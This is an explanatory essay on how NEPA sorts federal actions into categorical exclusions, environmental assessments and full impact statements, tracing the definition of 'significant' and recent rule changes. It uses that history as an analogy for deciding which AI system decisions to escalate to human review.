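# Environmental impact screening under NEPA as a precedent for escalating AI decisions to review

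## What does NEPA require, and why compare it with AI escalation?

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) is a United States law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a proposed action before going ahead. President Richard Nixon signed it on January 1, 1970. It applies to actions an agency funds or permits as well as those it carries out itself, so a private pipeline comes under the law if it needs a federal permit to cross federal land. The Act also created the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House body that advises agencies on how to comply. CEQ issued government-wide rules in 1978, and versions of them stayed in force until CEQ rescinded them in April 2025.

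Agencies take too many actions to write a long study of each, and most are minor. So they sort their actions into three levels of review, which range from almost no paperwork to a study that can take years. People who build or oversee AI systems have a similar sorting problem. A system may make thousands of decisions a day, and somebody has to decide which ones a human should see first.

### A duty to study, with no duty to decide a certain way

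Congress debated a national environmental policy for about ten years before it passed one. The Congressional Research Service's 2011 history, *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, traces the law's central requirement to a Senate hearing in April 1969. One witness, Lynton Caldwell, urged that the policy include an "action-forcing" part requiring agencies to evaluate the environmental effects of their proposals in the proposals themselves. Senator Henry Jackson, who had introduced the Senate bill, agreed that a declaration of policy was not enough. His amendment called for a "finding" that the responsible official had studied the impact. The committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills replaced the "finding" with a "detailed statement". That change probably mattered more than the committee expected, because an official can make a finding in one sentence, while a detailed statement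 gives outsiders something to read and dispute.

The duty survives in the current text of the U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (1970). It attaches to "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". For these, the agency must describe:

- the reasonably foreseeable effects, including the harms it cannot avoid;
- a reasonable range of alternatives, including doing nothing;
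- the relation between short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity;
- any irreversible commitment of federal resources.

Most of the weight falls on the word "significantly", whose meaning agencies and courts have argued over ever since.

Nothing in that list obliges the agency to choose the least harmful option. The Supreme Court made this clear in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed downhill ski resort at Sandy Butte in Washington State. The state's game department warned that the local herd of migratory mule deer could shrink by more than half. The Forest Service, which manages the national forests, estimated a possible loss of 15 percent and summarized the state's contrary view in its study of the proposal. The Court said the Service could have approved the resort without violating NEPA even if the whole herd would be lost,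 provided that it had first followed the required procedure. In the Court's words, NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Other laws may still forbid an unwise action. For example, the Endangered Species Act bars agencies from actions likely to jeopardize a listed species.

The Court returned to the point on May 29, 2025, in a dispute over a railway in the Uinta Basin. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* lists the decision as 8–0. E&E News' *Supreme Court sets tighter limits on NEPA reviews* reported that Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion described NEPA as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock".

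NEPA dictates no outcome, but the 1989 opinion gives two reasons why it would still affect agencies' decisions. First, an agency that must study effects early will learn of them before it has committed money and reputation to a plan. Second, publishing the study brings in people outside the agency. In the ski resort case, most of the expected harm to the deer came from private building around the resort, which the Forest Service did not control, so the study gave notice to the state and local governments that did. The Court thought such procedures "almost certain to affect" what agencies decide. That is an expectation about how officials behave, and confirming it would require a record of actual decisions.

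No agency has the power to enforce NEPA, so opponents of a project go to court if they think the study is inadequate or the agency should have written a longer one. Opinion on the Act has been divided for decades. The Congressional Research Service notes that environmental groups often call it the "Magna Carta" of environmental law, while critics blame it for complicated rules and delays that stall agency action.

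### The three levels of review

The agency that proposes the action also picks the level of review. The Council on Environmental Quality's one-page chart, *The NEPA Process* (2026), lists the questions in order: whether NEPA applies, whether the agency can use an exclusion, whether it can rely on an existing study, and, if not, whether the action would cause reasonably foreseeable significant effects.

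A *categorical exclusion* is a class of actions that an agency has found in advance normally has no significant effect, so the agency need not write an assessment or statement for an action in that class. The Interior Department's Bureau of Land Management has exclusions for putting up snow fences and for building nesting platforms for wild birds. The Congressional Research Service stresses in a more recent report that an exclusion is not an exemption from NEPA. The agency must ordinarily still look for *extraordinary circumstances*, features that may give a particular, normally excluded action a significant effect. A snow fence across the path of a migrating herd, for example, might have such an effect.

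An *environmental assessment* (EA) is a short public document in which the agency works out whether it must write a full statement. Suppose the company's pipeline is short but crosses a stream, and the agency can't yet tell whether the digging would do lasting damage. It can use an assessment to find out. If the agency concludes that the effects are not significant, it issues a *finding of no significant impact* (FONSI) and may proceed. Otherwise, it writes the full statement.

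If an agency is unsure whether an action would have significant effects, it must do a brief assessment. CEQ's chart leads to an assessment when the answer is "no or unsure", and the statute likewise prescribes one where the significance of an effect is "unknown". The agency may neither approve the action without this review nor go straight to a full statement, the most expensive study. *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014), by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, includes a chart that led to a full statement if the answer after the assessment was "yes or maybe". CEQ's 2026 chart has only "yes" and "no" at that point, so it doesn't show what an agency should do if it is still unsure.

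An *environmental impact statement* (EIS) is the full study of effects and alternatives that an agency must write when significant effects are reasonably foreseeable. The Forest Service wrote one for the Sandy Butte resort, comparing several sizes of development and recommending the second largest, with 16 lifts and room for 8,200 skiers at a time. It circulated a draft, and the final version included criticisms from the state game department, a local citizens' council, Friends of the Earth and others. The final version also listed ways to reduce the harm, such as restricting travel on certain roads in the fawning season. The regional forester then approved the permit as recommended and told his staff to work out protective measures with local officials.

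### How many actions fall at each level

In 2014, GAO reported that CEQ had estimated that about 95 percent of NEPA analyses are categorical exclusions, less than 5 percent are environmental assessments and less than 1 percent are full impact statements. These well-known figures are less certain than they may seem, because many agencies do not routinely count their exclusions or assessments, and CEQ based its estimate on whatever information agencies sent in. However, GAO found the estimate consistent with the data on projects funded under the 2009 economic stimulus law.

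The shares also move around a good deal between agencies, because the agencies do different things.

| Agency and period | Analyses counted | Exclusions | Assessments | Full statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy, fiscal years 2008–2012 | 9,060 | 95% | 2.6% | 2.4% (includes "supplement analyses") |
| Forest Service, fiscal years 2008–2012 | 14,574 | 78% | 20% | 2% |

Officials at both agencies told GAO that these counts probably understate exclusions because their systems leave out some actions they consider routine, such as personnel and financial matters at the Department of Energy. The true share of exclusions may therefore be higher than 95 percent at some agencies, depending on what counts as an action.

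Even full statements, which agencies must file centrally, are hard to count exactly. GAO compared three tallies of draft and final statements for 2008 through 2012, which totaled 2,317, 2,321 and 2,363. The totals are close, but they count documents, and one project can produce several. *Measuring the Burden* (2020), a law review article on NEPA lawsuits, found little data on how many analyses agencies carry out each year. Counting has since improved. Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) uses a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory dataset of 120,000 NEPA documents from all three levels of review, the first to standardize them in this way.

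The figures are rough, but they support the conclusion that agencies handle the great majority of their actions through categories set in advance and reserve the full study for a small fraction. The percentages don't show whether agencies sorted their actions correctly. A 95 percent exclusion rate could mean that most government actions are harmless or that agencies are ignoring harm.

### The same problem in an AI system

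An AI system that does the purchasing for a hospital might reorder gloves, switch to a cheaper supplier of pump parts, or sign a ten-year contract that ties the hospital to a single maker of ventilators. Almost everyone would let the system reorder the gloves by itself but would want a person to approve the ventilator contract. The pump parts fall in between, and a quick check by someone who knows the equipment might be enough. A system that makes many decisions needs a rule for separating these cases before anyone knows how each decision will turn out.

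*Escalation* means sending a decision from an AI system to a human or a collective body, such as a hospital committee, company board or public authority, before the decision takes effect. *Over-escalation* is reviewing decisions that did not need it, and *under-escalation* is failing to review decisions that did. If an escalation rule gets no better at telling which decisions need review, lowering the threshold for review will reduce under-escalation only by adding to over-escalation. Over-escalation may also make review less effective, because a reviewer with a long queue of harmless cases has less attention for the harmful ones.

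Over-escalation is also much easier to see than under-escalation, because it produces a backlog and reviews that find nothing. A decision that wrongly skips review leaves no such trace, at least until the harm surfaces. An organization that adjusts its escalation rule in response to complaints will therefore tend to respond to the backlog rather than to missed reviews.

NEPA is a useful comparison mainly because the agency that wants to act also decides how closely to review its own proposal. An AI system that judges which of its own decisions to escalate is in the same position, with the same opportunity to choose the convenient answer. NEPA also has a combination of features that few other screening systems offer: more than half a century of practice, public criteria, court challenges to the chosen level of review that outsiders sometimes win, and data on how long review takes, at least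 for full environmental impact statements. Those finished in 2012 had taken 4.6 years on average, according to a professional association's count cited by GAO.

A higher level of review under NEPA means a more detailed study, but the same agency still makes the decision. Escalation, as defined here, gives the decision to someone else, so NEPA alone is poor evidence about what happens when a reviewer can refuse approval.

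NEPA reviews and AI reviews would also differ in volume. The federal government completed 197 final impact statements in 2012. An AI system that made a million decisions a day and sent 1 percent of them to full review would need 10,000 reviews a day. Either those reviews would have to be far shorter than an impact statement or the share of decisions reviewed would have to be far below 1 percent, and probably both.

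The question for AI is which decisions a system may take alone, which need a quick check, and which must wait for full human or collective review. NEPA's record can offer evidence from decades of similar screening on whether exclusions defined in advance are still applied only to the actions they were meant for, whether brief assessments catch what they should, and how much delay the process causes for the harm it prevents. It cannot directly settle which AI decisions belong in each group, because the agencies were sorting projects such as roads and timber sales.

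## What makes an environmental effect "significant"?

An agency must write a full impact statement for a major federal action that would "significantly" affect the environment. Congress did not define "significantly" in the original Act or in 2023, when it added definitions of terms such as "categorical exclusion" and "major Federal action", so judges and CEQ had to supply the meaning.

### A jail in lower Manhattan

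The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, made one of the earliest serious attempts to define "significant" in *Hanly v. Kleindienst* (1972). The General Services Administration, which constructs federal buildings, planned two towers of about 12 stories each beside the courthouse in Foley Square, one for offices and the other for a jail holding about 449 people. Neighbors, some from nearby apartment buildings, sued because the agency had not written an impact statement.

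The agency had first defended its choice in a short memorandum about utilities, public transport, trash and zoning. In an earlier appeal, the court accepted the memorandum for the office building but not for the jail, because the agency had ignored the possibility of riots, crime and extra traffic. The agency then wrote a 25-page assessment, in which it predicted four supply trucks a day and about 130 visitors, with no more than 20 inside at once. It also described dark, recessed windows and a 20-foot wall around the rooftop exercise area, which would keep the detainees mostly out of sight.

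The judges then had to decide what all this detail should prove. Almost every major federal action does some harm, they reasoned, so Congress must have meant "significantly" to pick out actions that do more harm than usual. The majority told agencies to look at two things:

- how far the harm from the action exceeds the harm from existing uses of the area;
- the absolute amount of harm, including what the action adds to conditions that are already bad.

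Neither measure works well alone. Comparing a project with existing uses makes sense because one more highway in an area full of roads usually matters less than a first road through a park. But if an agency made only that comparison, a polluted district could keep receiving new factories indefinitely, since each would resemble its neighbors. The agency also needs the absolute measure to identify when one more factory would make the air unbreathable.

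By these measures the jail looked insignificant. A much larger jail, with about 1,200 prisoners, already stood within two or three blocks of the apartments, and the city's zoning expressly allowed prisons. The court sent the case back anyway, mainly because the agency had made no finding on whether the jail would increase crime. It also ruled that an agency must notify the public and accept relevant facts from people before deciding whether effects are significant.

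Chief Judge Henry Friendly, dissenting, pointed out that "significant" can mean anything from "not trivial" to "momentous", and he thought Congress meant something near the bottom of that range. He would have required a full statement whenever harm was fairly arguable and let agencies handle truly minor actions informally. He warned that the majority's procedure would turn the preliminary decision into "a kind of mini-impact statement", which would be too much work for a trivial action and might replace the full statement in a doubtful case.

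The majority answered, correctly, that "arguably significant" is no clearer than "significant". But Friendly's version would still have changed the outcome in doubtful cases by requiring the agency to write the full statement. The majority expected agencies to do so voluntarily, to avoid the expense of a lawsuit. Later numbers fit Friendly's fear somewhat better than the majority's expectation. In the Forest Service's count for 2008–2012, assessments outnumbered full statements by ten to one, though this is weak evidence because most of those actions may really have been minor. In the jail case, the majority conceded that the agency would have finished much sooner if it had started with a full statement.

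### Context and intensity

In November 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality defined "significantly" for all federal agencies in section 1508.27 of its regulations. The definition required them to consider both context and intensity.

*Context* is the setting of an effect. Agencies had to consider several settings, including society as a whole, the affected region, the affected interests and the locality. For a project on one site, the local effects would usually matter most. Draining a pond, for example, may be insignificant nationally but significant for the town that gets its drinking water from it.

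*Intensity* is the severity of an effect. CEQ listed ten factors for judging it, given here in plain words with invented examples:

1. Benefits as well as harms. A dam stops floods and also drowns a valley.
2. Public health or safety. An incinerator would stand upwind of a school.
3. Unusual features of the place. A parking lot would border a wetland or a park.
4. Highly controversial effects. Biologists disagree about how many deer a resort would drive away.
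5. Highly uncertain effects, or unique or unknown risks. An agency wants to release a foreign beetle to eat a weed.
6. Precedent. A permit would allow the first mine in an untouched region.
7. Cumulative effects. A farm asks to be the tenth to draw water from the same stream.
8. Historic places and scientific or cultural resources. A road would cut through a burial ground.
9. Endangered or threatened species and their critical habitat. Loggers would work beside the nests of a protected owl.
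10. A threatened violation of environmental law. A plant's waste water might exceed a state limit.

Some of these are easy to apply. For example, an official can look up whether a building is on the National Register of Historic Places. Benefits, controversy, uncertainty, precedent and cumulative effects are harder to apply, but they are also the most useful for understanding screening in general.

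Under the 1978 text, an effect could be significant "even if the Federal agency believes that on balance the effect will be beneficial". An agency that proposes a dam will nearly always believe that the dam does more good than harm. If it could weigh the benefits against the harms before deciding whether to study the harms, it would seldom study them. The wording is less clear about a project with large benefits and hardly any harm, such as restoring a marsh. Read literally, it could require the longest and most expensive review for such a project, which seems a poor use of time.

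CEQ had used the phrase "highly controversial" in its 1971 guidelines, and the judges in the jail case disagreed about what it meant. The majority took it to mean a substantial dispute about the size, nature or effect of the action, so neighbors who simply disliked the plan did not make it controversial. Friendly thought the natural meaning included intense opposition, even where everyone agreed about the effects. Later courts usually followed the majority's reading, which is easier to defend. If opposition alone counted, any well-organized group could force a full study of a harmless project, and a harmful project in a place with no organized group might escape one.

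Officials went on confusing the two meanings for decades. The Department of the Interior had a similar phrase in its list of extraordinary circumstances. In its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), the department explained that it had deleted the phrase because people often took it to cover any controversy about the action. It added that its separate entry for highly uncertain effects covered the idea well enough. That is only partly convincing, because two experts can each be sure of their forecasts and still contradict each other, as the state and the Forest Service did over the mule deer at Sandy Butte. An official who trusts one of them may see no uncertainty.

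The uncertainty factor matters because an agency that knows little about a project can easily report that it found no evidence of harm. In 1978 CEQ made that lack of knowledge a reason for more study. Uncertain effects counted only if they were "highly" uncertain. Every forecast about a river or a forest is somewhat uncertain, so if any doubt were enough, nearly every action would need a full statement. The factor also covered unique or unknown risks, so an agency could not dismiss a new kind of hazard because nobody had measured it.

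Precedent concerns actions that are small in themselves but make later ones more likely. Suppose an agency permits the first pipeline across a protected valley. That pipeline may do little damage, but later applicants will cite it, and after a few more permits the agency will in effect have decided how the valley will be used. CEQ's text covered any action that "represents a decision in principle about a future consideration". An agency could reply that each later pipeline would get its own review, which is a fair answer unless the first permit has already made later ones awkward to refuse.

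The cumulative factor covers harm that adds up across actions. If ten farms each take 2 percent of a stream's summer flow, no single permit looks serious, but together they take a fifth of the water. CEQ required agencies to judge significance by the combined effect whenever they could reasonably anticipate one. An agency also could not avoid significance by calling an action temporary or "by breaking it down into small component parts". If it split a 50-mile road into ten 5-mile projects, it would still have to judge the whole road.

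### No weights and no cut-off

CEQ did not rank the ten factors or say how many had to be present. Six begin with "the degree to which", but CEQ did not say what degree was enough for any of them. The cumulative factor comes closest to a firm rule. Under it, significance exists if an agency can reasonably anticipate a cumulatively significant impact, which is circular.

In practice, the list gave officials factors to consider and left the conclusion to them. Two competent officials could apply it to the same project, choose different levels of review, and each write a respectable explanation. That made outcomes hard to predict for a company planning a project, its opponents, and the agency's own lawyers. Outsiders could still use the list to point out a factor the agency had skipped, for example if it had never mentioned an endangered fish in the stream. Showing that the agency had given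 the fish too little weight was much harder, because the regulation didn't specify how much weight each factor should get.

Defenders of judgment can point out that the same action does different amounts of harm in different places. The majority in the jail case thought that a jail might have an adverse impact at Park Avenue and 72nd Street that it would not have near Foley Square. No single threshold for floor area or number of prisoners would capture that difference. Numerical thresholds also give more weight to effects that are easy to count. The majority doubted that the neighbors' distaste for living near a jail could be considered, partly because it could not be measured.

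With a numerical threshold, everyone knows in advance which side they are on. It is also easy to apply and leaves an agency less room to reach the convenient answer. A threshold would be very attractive for an AI system, because no official could weigh ten factors for every decision.

Agencies already use numbers to define some exclusions. The Agriculture Department's current regulation, *National Environment Policy Act* (2026), excludes certain land clearing of up to 15 acres, some housing for up to four families on less than 10 acres, and emergency farm aid with a total cost share below $5,000.

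How well these limits work depends on how closely the quantity they measure tracks environmental damage. Acres cleared are a reasonable stand-in for damage to soil and plants, though a 15-acre limit gives a landowner a reason to clear 15 acres this year and 15 more the next. Dollars are a worse stand-in, but the Council on Environmental Quality's *Agency NEPA Procedures Template*, a model text from September 2025, suggests that agencies consider a non-binding dollar threshold for calling an action "major", which is part of deciding whether NEPA applies at all. Friendly described the problem in 1972, when he called the Foley Square office building major in a monetary sense but obviously insignificant for the environment. An action that costs little, such as releasing a beetle, can also have significant effects.

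At the Agriculture Department, an official who finds that a project is under the acreage limit must still check for extraordinary circumstances, such as a protected species on the land. This seems sensible. Numerical limits suit actions that an agency has seen many times, provided that someone still checks for unusual cases. They are much less useful for rare and complicated projects, because the agency has little experience on which to base a limit.

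### How the government-wide test ended

CEQ kept its 1978 definition until July 2020, when it issued new rules under President Trump. The new rules replaced "context" with the "potentially affected environment", "intensity" with the "degree" of the effects, and the ten factors with a shorter list. Under President Biden, CEQ restored three other parts of the 1978 regulations in April 2022, then brought back context and intensity, with a revised set of factors, in May 2024.

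By then, CEQ's power to issue such rules was in doubt. The Act made CEQ only an adviser, so its claim to bind other agencies rested largely on a 1977 order from President Carter that told CEQ to write regulations and agencies to follow them. In November 2024, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., concluded that CEQ had no authority to issue binding regulations. The case, *Marin Audubon Society v. FAA*, concerned sightseeing flights over national parks near San Francisco.

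President Trump revoked the Carter order on January 20, 2025. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) announced the following month that it was withdrawing its regulations, and the withdrawal took effect on April 11. CEQ's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), published on January 8, made the change final. CEQ had received about 108,000 comments, most of them form letters and only about 457 unique. It reported that none had changed its view that it could not bind other agencies without the order.

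Context and intensity is therefore no longer a binding government-wide test, and no other binding definition has replaced it. The old factors have not disappeared entirely. They appear in decades of court opinions, and the Department of the Interior has said it will apply its earlier procedures to applications that are already well advanced. The Agriculture Department's new regulation also still uses the phrase, in an exclusion for surveys and research "clearly limited in context and intensity".

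Agencies now write their own definitions, many of them with CEQ's template at hand. In the template the Council on Environmental Quality went back to the wording of 2020. An agency analyzes the potentially affected environment and the degree of the effects, and in judging the degree it *may* consider:

- short-term and long-term effects;
- beneficial and adverse effects;
- effects on public health and safety;
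- economic effects;
- effects on the quality of life of the American people.

Of the ten intensity factors, only benefits and public health have a clear counterpart in the new list. It omits controversy, uncertainty, precedent, cumulative harm, historic sites, endangered species and threatened violations of law. Agencies can restore some of these, because the template leaves space for a list of relevant natural resources. The two new factors, economic effects and quality of life, are so broad that almost any project involves both. An official could cite them to support either a longer review or a shorter one.

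### Two current definitions

The Departments of Energy and Agriculture have both adopted the template's five considerations, but they use them in different tests. The Department of Energy's *National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) Implementing Procedures* (2026), dated July 13, leave significance to the department's "expert judgment". The Agriculture Department's regulation, which took effect in April 2026, requires its officials to explain more.

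| | Department of Energy | USDA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Guidance, from which the department may depart case by case | Regulation |
| The five considerations | Officials "should" consider them | Officials "should" consider them |
| Additional considerations | Whether nature can recover from construction damage; the need to comply with other laws | Officials "shall" compare acting with not acting, and consider irreversible commitments of federal resources |
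| If significance is unknown | Environmental assessment | Environmental assessment |

The Department of Energy's procedures give construction as an example of work whose damage is partly reversible, because the builder can replant the site and return it to its original condition or to a working ecosystem. The department treats such reversible effects as not significant over the long term. Reversibility is sensible to consider, and the 1978 list had no separate factor for it. But an official must predict the recovery before the digging starts, and the prediction may be wrong.

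Energy's officials should also acknowledge that a facility will not get permission to operate unless it complies with other laws. In 1978 CEQ treated a threatened violation of such laws as a sign of significance, whereas Energy assumes that the laws will work.

Agriculture's comparison with not acting is useful in forests. Thinning trees does some harm, but leaving them may lead to a worse fire, and an official who ignored that risk would misjudge the project. The danger is that officials will start asking whether the project is a good idea rather than whether its effects are large. Agencies tend to favor their own projects, which is why CEQ refused in 1978 to let them dismiss effects as insignificant just because they judged them beneficial on balance.

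The largest change concerns harm that builds up across projects. Under the Energy Department's procedures, which cite the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on the Uinta Basin railway, staff ordinarily should not consider the effects of separate projects. Interior's new rule removed the requirement to analyze direct, indirect and cumulative impacts, according to Columbia Law School's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026). The environmental law group Earthjustice objected in its comments that Interior had unlawfully narrowed the effects it must consider and could not exclude climate change when judging significance.

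CEQ's 1978 ban on splitting projects into smaller actions has also weakened. Interior now lets its bureaus combine several categorical exclusions to cover one project with several smaller actions, and CEQ, in its template, invites other agencies to explain how they would do the same. Officials must still look for extraordinary circumstances, but an agency can now approve a whole project because each part is normally harmless, which is close to the reasoning that CEQ had prohibited.

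When the Agriculture Department published its final rule, it acknowledged that some commenters feared separate definitions would produce confusion and inconsistency. Supporters of CEQ's withdrawal had argued that each agency knows its own programs best. Both can be right, since a definition that suits power plants may suit forests badly, and a company that needs permits from two departments may have to satisfy both definitions.

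A second company might plan to cross the same stream a mile above the short pipeline in the earlier example. Under the Energy Department's procedures, mud that clears within a season would probably not be significant in the long term, and staff would normally leave the second pipeline out of the analysis. An Agriculture Department official would have to compare the first pipeline with what would happen if nobody built it. If the fuel would otherwise travel by truck along the bank, the pipeline might look like an improvement. Under the 1978 test, the official would also have had to consider the combined effect of both crossings on the fish.

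## How are routine actions excluded from review in advance?

An agency that creates a categorical exclusion makes one decision about a class of actions before anyone has proposed a particular one. Its staff can then approve thousands of such actions without writing an assessment for any of them. Agencies have used exclusions since the late 1970s, and more than 80 agencies now have over 2,000 between them. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *White House Issues Guidance on Categorical Exclusions Under NEPA* (2026), a notice for small businesses, gives road repair, walking trail upkeep and equipment upgrades as examples.

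One of the 2,000 exclusions covers large batteries that store electricity for the power grid. It comes from the Department of Energy's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Procedures* (2024), which took effect that May. Grid batteries are a useful example because they are neither trivial nor obviously dangerous, and because the department published its evidence and its replies to critics.

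### Creating the class

CEQ published its current instructions on April 9, 2026. They are advice and do not bind agencies. CEQ's chairman, Katherine Scarlett (2026), in *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions*, asks an agency to:

1. write a *substantiation record*, the evidence that actions in the class normally have no significant effect;
2. consult CEQ, typically for 30 days;
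3. announce the exclusion in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and tell readers where to find the record.

The agency may invite public comments, but NEPA does not require it to.

CEQ's rules still required public comment when the Department of Energy drafted the battery exclusion. The department asked for suggestions in November 2022, published a proposal a year later, and received about 115 submissions on it and two related changes. Some commenters worried about thermal runaway, in which one overheating battery cell overheats the cells next to it and starts a fire. The department responded by requiring each project to meet the current National Fire Protection Association standard for these systems, which covers gas detection, fire control and emergency plans. The most specific fire protection in the final text came from these comments. Under the 2026 steps, the department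 could have published the exclusion without asking for comments.

Scarlett also asks agencies to write exclusions in plain language and state any limits on size or place, such as "less than one mile in length" or "in previously disturbed areas". The battery exclusion limits projects to land that people have already altered or a "small" area next to it, but sets no limit on acres or megawatts. The department expected most projects to need 15 acres or less, but refused some commenters' requests to make 15 acres the maximum.

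The department argued that a project's size is a poor guide to the damage it does. Better batteries store more power on the same plot, so a cap on megawatts could deny the exclusion to a project that does no more harm than an older one. The same rule removed a 20-mile limit on rebuilding powerlines and a 10-acre limit on solar projects. The department cited assessments of solar projects larger than 1,000 acres, on land already disturbed, that had found no significant effects.

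This is a fair criticism of those numbers, but an official must now decide what counts as "small" by looking at the surrounding land and the usual practice in the industry. A neighbor can use a map to check whether a project covers 15 acres, but has no similar way to check whether it is small for its surroundings.

### Evidence from past reviews

An agency often justifies a new exclusion by citing its past environmental assessments. If every assessment of a certain kind of project ended in a finding of no significant impact (FONSI), the agency infers that the next such project won't have a significant impact either and that assessing it would waste time. To support its exclusion for batteries, the Department of Energy cited assessments of systems from about 20 to 225 megawatts, including three on sites next to disturbed land.

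Agencies may also rely on published research, another agency's exclusion for similar work, or the judgment of experienced staff. They can cite full impact statements too, but because those statements cover actions expected to have significant effects, the agency must explain how they support the conclusion that the excluded class does not. Scarlett wants the amount of evidence to match the likely harm, so an exclusion for actions with negligible effects may need only a brief explanation.

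A run of FONSIs is limited as evidence because each one is a forecast, and an agency could issue fifty without ever visiting the sites afterward. Commenters made this point about the battery record, noting that some of its systems had not been built. The department replied that the country had about 16 gigawatts of large batteries by the end of 2023, which provided experience to learn from. This answers part of the objection, but the 16 gigawatts included batteries that companies had only planned.

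*CEQ Finalizes Guidance for Categorical Exclusions*, a commentary from the Center for Progressive Reform, explains that CEQ's 2010 guidance required an agency to check whether the forecasts in its past assessments had been right, or to offer other evidence such as a trial project or a review of the research. It was not enough to cite many past assessments that had never led to a full statement. By contrast, the 2026 guidance lets agencies use follow-up data if they have it, and Scarlett adds that they have no duty to collect any.

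Another difficulty is that a past project may have been harmless because it was managed very carefully. The Department of Energy's *Technical Support Document* (2024), which contains the evidence for the 2024 rule, describes a plan to rebuild a 47-mile powerline in Washington State, widening the cleared strip and felling 217 trees. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that owns the line, rated the effects as low or moderate and issued a FONSI. Bonneville writes protective measures into its construction contracts, and its own staff monitor the work.

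If a past finding depended on such measures, Scarlett advises the agency to write them into the exclusion. For example, if an agency found a project harmless because the builder would work only at a certain time of year, the exclusion should have the same seasonal limit. The powerline exclusion instead requires general "best management practices", which are easier to apply across the country but much vaguer than a list of measures for one line.

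### A much thinner record

The Department of Energy created a more ambitious exclusion in February 2026, for advanced nuclear reactors. It covers the siting, construction, operation and decommissioning of both power and experimental reactors, with no limit on output. The department's *Categorical Exclusion for Advanced Nuclear Reactors Written Record of Support* (2026) cites six environmental assessments and two full impact statements. According to the department, none of the eight found significant consequences.

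Eight clean results are weak statistical evidence. If 30 percent of such reactors had significant effects, eight chosen at random would all be clean about 6 percent of the time. It would take roughly a hundred clean results to rule out a rate of 3 percent with the same confidence. This calculation also assumes that the reviewers were right every time and that the eight projects were typical of future ones. Several of the eight were very small, including a reactor of less than 100 kilowatts inside an existing building at Idaho National Laboratory.

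Besides citing the eight reviews, the department argues from physics and engineering that the amount of radioactive material in a reactor limits how bad an accident can be, and that modern fuels and passive safety systems contain that material. This argument is stronger than the eight reviews because it can apply to a reactor that nobody has built yet. But it depends on the details of each design, so the exclusion's first condition requires an official to determine that a project's design and fuel "reduce sufficiently" the risk of harm beyond the site. That determination covers a large part of what an assessment would have examined, so the decision to exclude the whole class settles rather little in advance.

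The Department of Energy (2026) put the reactor exclusion into effect on February 2, the day it published the notice, and accepted comments until March 4. Clean Air Task Force (2026) supported the idea of an exclusion for advanced reactors but asked for a proper comment process, a suitable scope and an adequate record. Its complaint about the timing is reasonable, because once an exclusion takes effect, the agency has less reason to listen to people who point out mistakes and may already have approved a project.

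### How often is "normally"?

Congress defined a categorical exclusion as a category of actions that an agency has determined "normally" does not significantly affect the environment, but it didn't say how often "normally" is. CEQ interprets the word as "considerably more often than not", which means well over half the time. Because CEQ gave no number, one official might require 70 percent and another 95.

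The difference matters a great deal when the class is large. Suppose an agency takes 1,000 actions a year under one exclusion, and its staff catch nine out of ten of those with significant effects when they check for extraordinary circumstances. The figures below are invented.

| Share of the class that is harmless | Harmful actions a year | Harmful actions the staff miss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 20 |
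| 95% | 50 | 5 |
| 99% | 10 | 1 |

If an agency loosely interprets "normally" in the definition of a categorical exclusion, it has to rely much more on the later check for extraordinary circumstances. If an AI system made a million excluded decisions a day and 99 percent were harmless, a check that caught 90 percent of the harmful ones would still miss 1,000 a day.

Most real classes are probably far safer than the top row. Agencies also have reason to be careful because a court can reject an exclusion that lacks support, as a federal appeals court did with a Forest Service exclusion in *Sierra Club v. Bosworth* (2007). CEQ could not reasonably have read "normally" as "always", because even a snow fence can do serious damage in the wrong place. But it could have named a percentage, or required a higher one where a single mistake would be serious.

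CEQ has also dropped an older requirement about combined effects. According to the Congressional Research Service, CEQ's rules used to require evidence that a class of actions had no significant effect "individually or in the aggregate". The 2026 guidance omits "in the aggregate".

Congress can write an exclusion into law without anyone having to show that the actions are normally harmless. The agency may then have to apply the exclusion even when it can foresee significant effects, unless Congress has told it to check for extraordinary circumstances. Exclusions written into law can also take effect quickly. In December 2014, Congress excluded certain renewals of grazing permits, and officials could use the exclusion as soon as the law passed. When Congress instead told the Department of Transportation to propose exclusions for railroad projects, the department published its first notice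 in June 2016 and its final rule in October 2018. If excluded actions turn out to be harmful, an agency can narrow an exclusion it created, but only Congress can change one it wrote into law.

### Applying an exclusion to one project

Suppose a company wants a federal loan to build a grid battery on a paved lot beside a substation, and part of the battery would extend into an adjoining meadow.

An official at the Department of Energy would first ask whether the project fits the class. The paved lot is disturbed land, but the official would have to decide whether the strip of meadow is small enough. The company would also have to comply with local zoning and the fire standard. The department also applies five general conditions, which it summarized in the 2024 rule, to this exclusion and many others. In short, the project must not:

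- threaten to violate environmental, health or safety requirements;
- require a new or greatly expanded waste facility;
- stir up existing contamination in an uncontrolled way;
- risk significant effects on sensitive resources, such as wetlands or historic sites;
- involve invasive species, unless the company meets certain safeguards.

If the meadow contained a wetland that the battery might seriously damage, the project would fail the fourth condition. The company could move the whole battery onto the pavement and try again.

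The official would then look for extraordinary circumstances, which under the 2024 rule included scientific controversy, uncertain effects, unknown risks and unresolved conflicts over the use of resources. The official also had to make sure that the company had not split up a larger project. The department said it could still combine its battery and solar exclusions for a battery beside a solar farm, as long as it analyzed the effects of the whole project.

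Suppose the battery uses a new chemistry and nobody has tested how it burns at full size. That unknown risk is an extraordinary circumstance. Under the 2026 guidance, the official may still use the exclusion after concluding that significant harm is unlikely, or after the company changes the project to avoid the harm. Otherwise the department must write an assessment or a full statement. An agency can set stricter rules in its own procedures.

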